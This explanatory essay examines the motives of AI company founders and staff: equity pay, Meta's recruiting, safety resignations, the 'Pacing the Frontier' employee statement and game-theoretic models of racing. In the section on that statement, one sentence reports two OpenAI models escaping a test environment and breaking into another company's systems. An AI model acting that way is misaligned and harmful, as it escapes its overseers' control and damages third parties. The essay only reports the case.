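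The November entries also raise the question of whether Brockman was honest with Musk. He wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that the judge cited this note when she refused to dismiss Musk's fraud claim. OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why the founders should not make such a promise, and that they never made it. The surrounding text supports that reading. But Brockman also wrote that Musk could "correctly" say that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company without him.

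### Altman's equity, Musk's control and Hassabis's patience

Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and his defenders often cite this as proof that money does not drive him. It is evidence against a simple profit motive, but not against ambition, given how much he wanted to be chief executive. If he still had no equity in 2026, he had given up a lot of money, because a stake like Brockman's would be worth about $30 billion. Refusing equity at the start would have meant giving up much less. When the investor Vinod Khosla made his early investment, OpenAI was valued at $1 billion, so a 3% stake was worth $30 million. A man who was already rich could easily decline that and gain a reputation for being disinterested.

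Musk's choices also suggest that he cared about something other than money. OpenAI offered him shares in its for-profit arm several times after he left, and he declined them. When he reviewed the announcement of that arm in 2019, his only request was that OpenAI say clearly that he had no financial interest in it. He had walked away from a negotiation over majority control, and did not want a minority holding without it. He may have thought the shares were worthless, because in December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% without a dramatic change. But OpenAI was still willing to give him shares in October 2022, when that forecast looked much less sound.

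It is harder to tell whether Musk wanted control out of ambition or belief in the mission, and the same is true of Anthropic's founders. Khosla told Lichtenberg that Musk seemed to want OpenAI as "a private fiefdom", but he admitted that he had not witnessed the internal battles, and his firm stood to gain from OpenAI's success.

*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises *The AGI Chronicles*, journalist Kevin Roose's book about the leading developers. In this account, Hassabis expected scientists and global leaders to govern the laboratory that developed modern AI, and to show the technology to the public only after solving the big problems. VandeHei describes him as a purist forced to sprint in a race he did not want. Hassabis already has a Nobel Prize, so he could wait if he mainly wanted recognition, yet Google DeepMind competes as hard as its rivals.

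Hassabis's preference for slower development might be partly self-interested, since a developer that has fallen behind benefits when the others slow down. By VandeHei's account, he doubted that simply making models larger would work, and his rivals gained a long lead by doing it. He has nevertheless acted on his stated view to some extent. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, credits him with first proposing a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, which other AI leaders then endorsed. If his preference is sincere, it has had little visible effect on his own laboratory's pace, most likely because of his superiors at Google and the competition.

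### Leaders who distrust one another

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks most cynics are wrong about what motivates AI leaders. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, takes from Roose's book the idea that Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, each believe the other two cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Each therefore sincerely thinks the world would be best served if his own company won. Cowen does not deny that the men are selfish. He thinks they want power, meaning a great ability to achieve their ends, and see little difference between getting it and doing good. He thinks they worry about safety but worry even more about losing the race.

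The founders' records fit this description well. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google. Brockman and Sutskever refused to work under Musk because they did not trust him with AGI. Amodei, who by VandeHei's account deeply distrusts Altman, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Musk launched xAI in 2023 after his break with OpenAI. Each time, people who feared that someone else would control AI tried to build it themselves, and the number of competitors grew. Their fears may have been reasonable, but if each of Cowen's three men is right about the other two, nobody should trust any of them.

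Amodei's hero, according to VandeHei, is Leo Szilard, a physicist who reasoned the same way. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged his colleagues to keep it secret. He then drafted the letter that led to the Manhattan Project, because he feared that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first, and later fought to restrain its use. Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb. VandeHei finds it unclear whether China or Altman is the reckless party in Amodei's version.

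Cowen argues that the leaders cannot be in it just for the money because each already has plenty, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Musk was already rich in 2017 and still wanted another $80 billion for Mars, and Brockman wrote his question about a billion dollars before he had that much. The quarrel also cannot explain the whole race, because Google and Meta have bought enormous numbers of chips too, and neither company's leader is one of the three men Cowen describes.

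Cowen proposes that observers judge any theory by whether it explains spending on computing power, which costs money and is still accelerating despite talk of a pause. This is a sensible test of whether the leaders intend to slow down, but it cannot separate belief in the mission from a wish for profit, because either could justify the spending. Ambition and belief in the mission lead to different choices when a leader could let someone else succeed. OpenAI promises in its charter to do that, but the founders' disputes ended in new laboratories far more often than in cooperation.

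### How sincere belief and self-interest coincide

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach. People who reason this way believe their conclusions, so they are not lying. They search hard for flaws in unwelcome arguments, accept welcome ones after a quick look, and stop thinking once they have an answer they like.

A small bias can have a large effect on an argument with several steps. Suppose that someone is deciding whether to found an AI company for the good of the world. The case for it depends on four judgements:

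- nobody can stop the technology
- the likely winner would misuse it
- the new company has a real chance of getting ahead
- its entry will not make the race more dangerous

Suppose also that an impartial observer would give each judgement a 60% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all four are correct is then 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A founder who leans towards the answer they want each time, and puts each chance at 85%, gets 0.85⁴, or about 52%. None of the four estimates is absurd, but the founder now thinks the case for the company is more likely right than wrong.

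Brockman and Sutskever described something very similar in their own thinking. By their own account, they were satisfied with their equity in 2017 and so never seriously examined the danger of giving Musk control. They had not decided that money mattered more than preventing a dictatorship. They compared their attitude to that of AI experts who dismissed safety because they did not really expect to build AGI.

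Musk's views on OpenAI's structure also changed with his position. In November 2015 he suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better than a nonprofit alone, and in 2017 he had a for-profit company registered for the purpose. By 2026 he owned a competitor, and he told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". Self-interest is an obvious explanation, but he could also have sincerely objected to a conversion that went ahead without him. Brockman had written in his journal that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from" Musk.

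Sincere belief in the mission would be common among founders even if nobody's reasoning were biased, because people who concluded that another laboratory would make things worse did not found one. Those who did had the most confidence in their own judgement and the least in everyone else's. This selection makes a founder's sincere belief weak evidence that the mission is a good idea.

### Warnings and regulatory capture

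Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the American airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline on the main routes. In arguments about AI, people often use the term more loosely for any rules shaped to favour established companies. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, makes the same accusation but rejects the term, because he thinks big business created the rules and so does not need to capture them.

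In November 2026 Amodei published a set of principles for AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as an employee, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

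Left-wing critics of the companies share some of this suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to claim that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout lists what AI companies have requested alongside their warnings: immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a ban on state laws.

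The simplest way rules can favour large companies is by imposing a fixed cost. If a law required every developer to spend $100 million a year on audits, Anthropic would pay about 0.15% of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, while a startup with revenue of $200 million would pay half. A law that covered only the most advanced developers would avoid this problem, but it could still help the leaders. Siegler compares the present mood to a caution flag in motor racing, which benefits the leader because drivers must slow down and may not overtake. A joint slowdown would also save money, and Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch.

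In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that such theories about the warnings are "clearly false". He argues in part that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

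His other main reason is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risk from superintelligent AI in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who presented OpenAI's executives with a plan for a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

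Altman's emails support Alexander on this point. In June 2015 Altman had drafted, or was planning, a public letter on regulation, so he evidently favoured regulation before he had a company that could benefit from it. But he was also thinking about how the letter would look alongside the new laboratory. He suggested to Musk that they wait until the laboratory was under way, so that he could release the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed "now that we are doing this".

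Alexander's evidence is strong enough to dismiss the idea that the leaders invented the danger to sell shares, but it is less effective against the narrower charge that they favour rules that suit them. Amodei can have believed in the danger since 2013 and still, through motivated reasoning rather than any plot, find it easier to see the merits of a law that Anthropic could comfortably obey. O'Callahan, who signed a July 2026 petition for a more deliberate pace, vouches in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) for the sincerity of every signatory he knows, but their sincerity is not evidence about who would gain from a particular law.

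Others reply that the leaders' conduct matters more than how long they have held their beliefs. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) points out that the heads of the labs signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023 and then accelerated. After they endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, their companies kept releasing models that beat their earlier ones. rahulxyz concludes that the public should ignore whatever the labs say about risk.

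Cowen starts from almost the same observation but concludes that the leaders, though they fear the technology, fear one another more. Until a binding agreement is available, a leader with these fears is hard to distinguish from one who never intended to slow down. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is a modest first sign of willingness to act alone.

Even if rahulxyz is right about the laboratories, that is not a reason to discount the danger. The academics in Alexander's survey have no models to sell or incumbents to protect, and their estimates would be just as alarming if every chief executive had said nothing about it.

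## Pay, careers and what employees want

Founders hold the largest personal stakes in the frontier developers, but thousands of employees own shares too. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of stock, or about $44 million each on average (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*). Employees train and test the models, and the best of them would be hard to replace. They could slow a company down if enough of them wanted to.

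### How equity pay works

A company that pays in equity grants an employee a promise of shares, or of options to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. The grant vests, meaning the employee earns it in portions, typically over about four years. Anyone who leaves early loses whatever has not vested.

Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange. They usually wait for a tender offer, a sale in which the company lets investors buy staff shares at a set price. Once the company is listed, they can sell more freely, though often in stages. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and will let them sell another 35% after it reports its results for 2026.

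Options tie an employee's wealth closely to the company's value. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average purchase price of $2.91, against a listing price of $83. Someone with 100,000 options stood to gain about $8 million at the listing price. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and ended the following day at $88.30, so that person's paper wealth fell by $2.3 million in two days.

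The average of $44 million exaggerates what most employees have. Cameron quotes an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 early ones more than $100 million, which would put the typical holding nearer $10 million. That is still enough to affect a person's judgement. If a two-month delay to a model lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, an employee with $10 million of stock would lose $100,000. Equity gives that employee little reason to work harder, because one engineer's effort hardly moves the share price, but it gives the whole staff a reason to prefer decisions that raise the price.

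Many employees have chosen to keep this exposure. In Anthropic's tender offer of early 2026, staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Some may have been delaying a tax bill, but the simplest explanation is that they expected the price to rise.

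OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of about 4,000. *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Tech Startup In History* (Low, 2026) reprints a Wall Street Journal article that compares this with stock pay at 18 other large technology companies in the year before each went public. After adjusting for inflation, the Journal found that OpenAI paid about 34 times the average of the others, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003. Stock pay was 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 15% at Google and about 6% on average. The OpenAI figures are projections the company showed investors in mid-2025, so the final numbers may differ somewhat.

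Such pay is evidence of how much rivals will bid, but much weaker evidence of what employees would accept, because a researcher who would happily do the work for $300,000 still receives the market price. *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025) reports that industry insiders estimate fewer than 1,000 people in the world can build the most advanced language models.

### Meta's recruiting campaign

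Meta had fallen behind in AI, and in 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to catch up by offering very large sums to people at the leading laboratories. His offers came close to testing what these researchers would do for money. The venture capitalist Deedy Das told Goldman that the offers started at $2 million a year, and later claimed on LinkedIn that Zuckerberg was negotiating at least $10 million a year in cash with candidates from big laboratories. The Journal reported that later packages ran to hundreds of millions of dollars and, in rare cases, $1 billion.

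More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that four notable researchers left together in June, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT who is now Meta's chief scientist. Others turned Meta down and took jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The most famous refusals came from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati had founded a few months earlier. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) relays a Wired report that Meta offered several of the startup's staff between $200 million and more than $1 billion, and that all of them declined. Meta said it had approached only a handful of people and made one sizeable offer. TechRepublic took the refusals as a sign that Murati's team cared more about independence than about money.

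That interpretation soon looked doubtful. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch initially turned Meta down but joined it in October 2025, Calcalist reports. Meta reportedly offered him up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure the company called "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. By April 2026, five of the startup's founding group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to The Next Web (2026).

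The original refusals could have made financial sense. A researcher who owned 2% of Thinking Machines would have held a stake worth $240 million in July 2025, when investors valued the startup at $12 billion. By November the startup was reportedly discussing a valuation of $50 billion, which would have raised the stake to $1 billion. Leaving for a $200 million offer from Meta would have lost the researcher money, especially if most of the shares had not yet vested. Anthropic's staff had even more to lose by leaving. Investors valued their company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed, so the shares of anyone who refused Meta that summer and stayed rose more than tenfold in value.

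They could not have known this, and some would surely have refused anyway. But a shrewd investor would have turned Meta down as readily as an idealist, so the refusals do not prove idealism. Tulloch's change of mind is not clear proof of greed either. The startup's value was apparently still rising when he left, he gave personal reasons, and he had previously spent 11 years at Meta.

Money was also not enough to keep everyone who accepted Meta's offers. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, according to The Decoder (2025). Ruoming Pang joined Meta from Apple for a package reportedly worth more than $200 million but left for OpenAI after seven months, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* adds that the package depended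 on milestones, so he probably gave up a large part of it. However, OpenAI had pursued him for months and may well have made up the difference.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many people it approached, so outsiders can't calculate an acceptance rate. The campaign does show that enough money could move some leading researchers from a stronger laboratory to a weaker one. Das thinks that "a lot more people are mercenary than they let on", while many others are already too rich to be bought. A second fortune changes a person's life less than the first, so other motives may matter more to the researchers who have been in the field longest.

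### What scientists give up pay for

Economists have studied the same trade-off at more ordinary salaries. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, asked whether researchers accept lower wages in return for the freedom to pursue and publish their own work. Comparing different scientists would be misleading, because the most able tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern therefore compared the multiple job offers that each postdoctoral biologist in his sample had received. Employers that allowed more scientific freedom offered markedly less money. This result depended on comparing offers made to the same person, and it persisted when Stern left out academic jobs.

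Publishing can also make it easier for a scientist to get the next job, because it creates a public record of their work. Stern's biologists may therefore have later earned back part of the pay they gave up.

Scientists also differ in how much they value this freedom. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A Taste for Science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Students who preferred industry cared less about independence, publishing and peer recognition than those who preferred academia, and more about salary and access to resources. If AI researchers sort themselves the same way, frontier developers' growing secrecy will bother their staff less than it would bother researchers who stayed at universities.

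Both studies predate the AI boom. A biologist who gave up a few thousand dollars a year to publish might have chosen differently if the gap had been a few million. The students' interest in resources is more relevant to AI researchers today. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that top AI researchers say they care deeply about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A few companies have most of the computing power, so a researcher with no interest in money could easily end up at the same laboratory as one who cared only about money, and both would want to train the next large model.

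### Status and movement between rivals

Working on a leading model also brings status. Erik Meijer, a former engineering director at Meta, told Goldman that high pay will not keep people at a company their peers regard as "a black mark on your resume". In his view, prestige compounds because the best researchers want to work with other good researchers. A laboratory that falls behind can therefore lose staff as well as customers, so even a manager with no interest in sales has a reason to keep up.

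Wired reported in mid-2025 that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week. Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, said when she left the company in 2026 that the role was taking a toll on her health. Within days there were reports that she would rejoin OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors.

Researchers often move between competitors. In a single month of 2026, Google lost two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. OpenAI has made moving easier by dropping its rule that new employees must stay six months before any equity vests. Some researchers want to own shares in a company before it goes public. Others, according to Axios, fear that AI will soon automate enough of their work to weaken their bargaining power, which gives them a reason to earn as much as possible now. A source told Axios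 that Dario Amodei worries about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

People who can leave so easily have power over their employers. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many employees trusted him and disliked how the board had acted, but the crisis had also put in doubt their pending tender offer, which valued the company at $86 billion.

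### Resignations and exit agreements

Resigning over safety can mean giving up money, though how much depends on where the person goes next. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. His resignation is good evidence that he objected to OpenAI's priorities, but he cannot have lost much money by it, given how much Anthropic's shares have since risen in value.

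Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, took a greater risk. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox the following month that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The company's documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

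Vested equity is pay that an employee has already earned, so under the agreements former staff risked losing past pay if they spoke out. OpenAI could also exclude them from tender offers, which were almost their only chance to sell their shares. After the report appeared, Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares after all.

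In June 2024 former employees said in an open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. A California law in force since January 2026 now protects safety staff at large developers who report catastrophic dangers. Ordinary equity still discourages criticism, because former employees who own shares lose money if their criticism is effective. A stock market listing reduces the company's control over former employees, because they can sell their shares on an exchange without its permission.

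Each resignation over safety also leaves a staff that is, on average, slightly more comfortable with the company's course.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

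They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they want the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

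The researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatories on the first evening by each company's headcount on LinkedIn:

| Employer | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

So about 4% of the staff at these companies had signed. Mowshowitz judged that senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the rest. The other 96% may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the statement. Some who agreed were evidently cautious, because 267 of the 1,134 people on a copy of the list saved that day had withheld their names (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

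The statement had support from management as well as staff. Amodei signed it, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most signatories took little risk with their employers, so their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than Kokotajlo's refusal.

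The 70 public comments on akrolsmir's copy are more revealing. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, wrote that competition seems to constrain all the laboratories "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Swante Scholz, also at Google, worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. People who comment on a petition are probably more worried than those who only sign it, so these views may not be typical.

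The statement shows a gap between what its signatories would like everyone to do and what they do themselves. Geoff Penington, whom OpenAI pays to find big improvements in training, admitted that he used to wish they were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Scholz's worry is also about a current employer. Some signatories may stay because of their shares, or because they think a careful person does more good inside the company than outside. Others may simply believe that resigning would change nothing.

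Staff and employers have disagreed more openly about military work. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure to loosen limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signatories wanted their companies to turn down business that a rival could then accept, which would cost those companies more than if employees asked a government to prepare for a slowdown that would apply to everyone.

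Anthropic's filing created a class of shares that gives employees other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Most of those employees are large shareholders, while the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

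## The argument that competition outweighs individual motives

Many of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" spend their working days making models more capable. One explanation is that neither their wishes nor their managers' have much effect on what a frontier developer does, because rivals would overtake it if it did anything else. In full, the argument runs:

1. Several organisations are close enough to the frontier to overtake one another.
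2. A developer that slows down alone loses its position.
3. People who refuse to compete leave or lose their posts, and organisations that refuse fall behind. This is selection.
4. Therefore, replacing the people in charge would change little.

Frontier developers have close rivals. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). By then, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance with weights that anyone can download and modify, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

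There is also good evidence that slowing down alone hurts a developer. Customers switch quickly, as Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 suggests. Axios reports that American developers and officials fear China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down, and roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. The claims about selection and about replacing people are much less certain.

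Axios compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the race in similar terms. If the comparison is exact, a developer would keep racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped. Economists and philosophers have built formal models that show when this would happen.

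### A model of racing teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

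A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting safety, because differences in capability usually decide the race.

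The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth es to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

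s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ also equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the enmity falls to one half, both teams choose complete safety.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but the runner-up could threaten to overtake it by taking more risk. If the leader's safety level is s and its capability lead is Δ, the runner-up has to lower its own safety level to s − Δ to catch up. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up prefers to lose if s is Δ/e or lower, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is proportional to its lead.

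With µ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity ½ | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 4 and an enmity of one half, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

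Teams in this model are always safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Such knowledge can give teams reasons to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

Enmity is a motive, although people often cite models like this one to show that competition matters and motives don't. Halving enmity among five ignorant teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20%, a larger effect than many proposed regulations could be expected to have. Leaders who were less bothered by losing would run a safer race, even with the same number of competitors and the same technology. The model therefore supports the claim that decent people cut safety under competition, but not the claim that it makes no difference who those people are.

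### Races between profit-seeking firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts more of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though they expect the arrival of AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out suffers from a catastrophe just as much as one that stays in, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

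Competition could explain why the leaders of AI companies warn about their own products and ask for regulation. Even a firm that cared only about profit would benefit from a rule that slowed every firm in such a race. On this account, the firms want relief from competition with one another and need not be trying to keep newcomers out, although earlier critics called such requests regulatory capture.

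Firms don't always race in these models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, where α is the benefit of a firm's own progress and β the damage from its rival's. If both advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no risk of disaster. Both therefore do better by pacing themselves together when the effective yearly risk from racing is above

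(1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose that racing would raise profits by 10% a year and that safety advances at half the maximum speed. Two entirely selfish firms would then prefer a joint slowdown if the yearly risk of disaster were above 5%, because a disaster that bankrupted them would also hurt their shareholders.

Even if firms all prefer a joint slowdown, they may not keep one going, because each might still gain by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and that restraint is stable and racing is not when the risk is high. In between, both are stable, so identical firms with identical motives could race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma fails in this middle range, because a firm confident of its rival's restraint would not want to race.

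Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' earlier result that ignorance is safest. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up when they see a rival do so, which deters cheating. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build a long lead before anyone reacts. Real developers make many decisions over many years and keep their best models private for a time, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits them better.

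Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms ignore any harm to the public, but note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of that harm as their own loss. The motives of the people in charge would then matter most when the risk is close to the threshold between a race and a slowdown, because a little concern for the public could change the outcome.

### Why an unselfish laboratory might race

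A race can continue without a profit motive. For example, a laboratory might care only about avoiding a catastrophe, and believe that the risk of one is 10% if it leads the field and 20% if its rival does. If it races, it has a 50% chance of leading. If it slows down, the risk if it leads falls to 6%, but its chance of leading falls to 20%. By its own estimates, the overall risk is 15% if it races and 17.2% if it slows down, so it has a reason to race.

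| Choice | Risk from its own lead | Risk from the rival's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% of 10% = 5% | 50% of 20% = 10% | 15% |
| Slow down | 20% of 6% = 1.2% | 80% of 20% = 16% | 17.2% |

By its own figures, the laboratory makes the world safer by racing. This result depends mainly on how risky it thinks its rival is. If it put the rival's risk at 12%, the overall risk would be 11% if it raced and 10.8% if it slowed down, so it would slow down. The two choices are equally risky when the rival's risk is about 12.7%.

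Now suppose the rival reasons the same way. Each developer carries a 10% risk when racing and 6% when slow, but believes the other is twice as dangerous as it really is. Both therefore race, and the world faces a 10% risk. If they had trusted each other, both would have slowed down and the risk would have been 6%. Neither developer in this example is greedy or ambitious, but their mistaken distrust has raised the chance of catastrophe by two-thirds.

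An agreement could help even if the distrust remained. Suppose each laboratory expects a slowdown to reduce its rival's risk in the same proportion as its own, from 20% to 12%. If both slow down, each expects a total risk of 9%. If one cheats by racing, it leads 80% of the time and expects a total risk of 10.4%. Each would therefore keep to the agreement if it could see that the other was doing so. But a laboratory that thinks its rival would waste the extra time and remain at 20% expects a risk of 13% from a joint slowdown and 12% from cheating, so the agreement fails.

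In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley imagines a developer that sees about an 80% chance of a good outcome if it moves fast itself, and only about 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone would lower the developer's estimated chance of a good outcome, so RogerDearnaley considers it rational for Anthropic to ask for a slowdown that binds everyone while refusing to stop on its own. The reasoning is valid, but a developer estimates both probabilities itself, and few people judge impartially whether they are more careful than their competitors.

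### An experimental race

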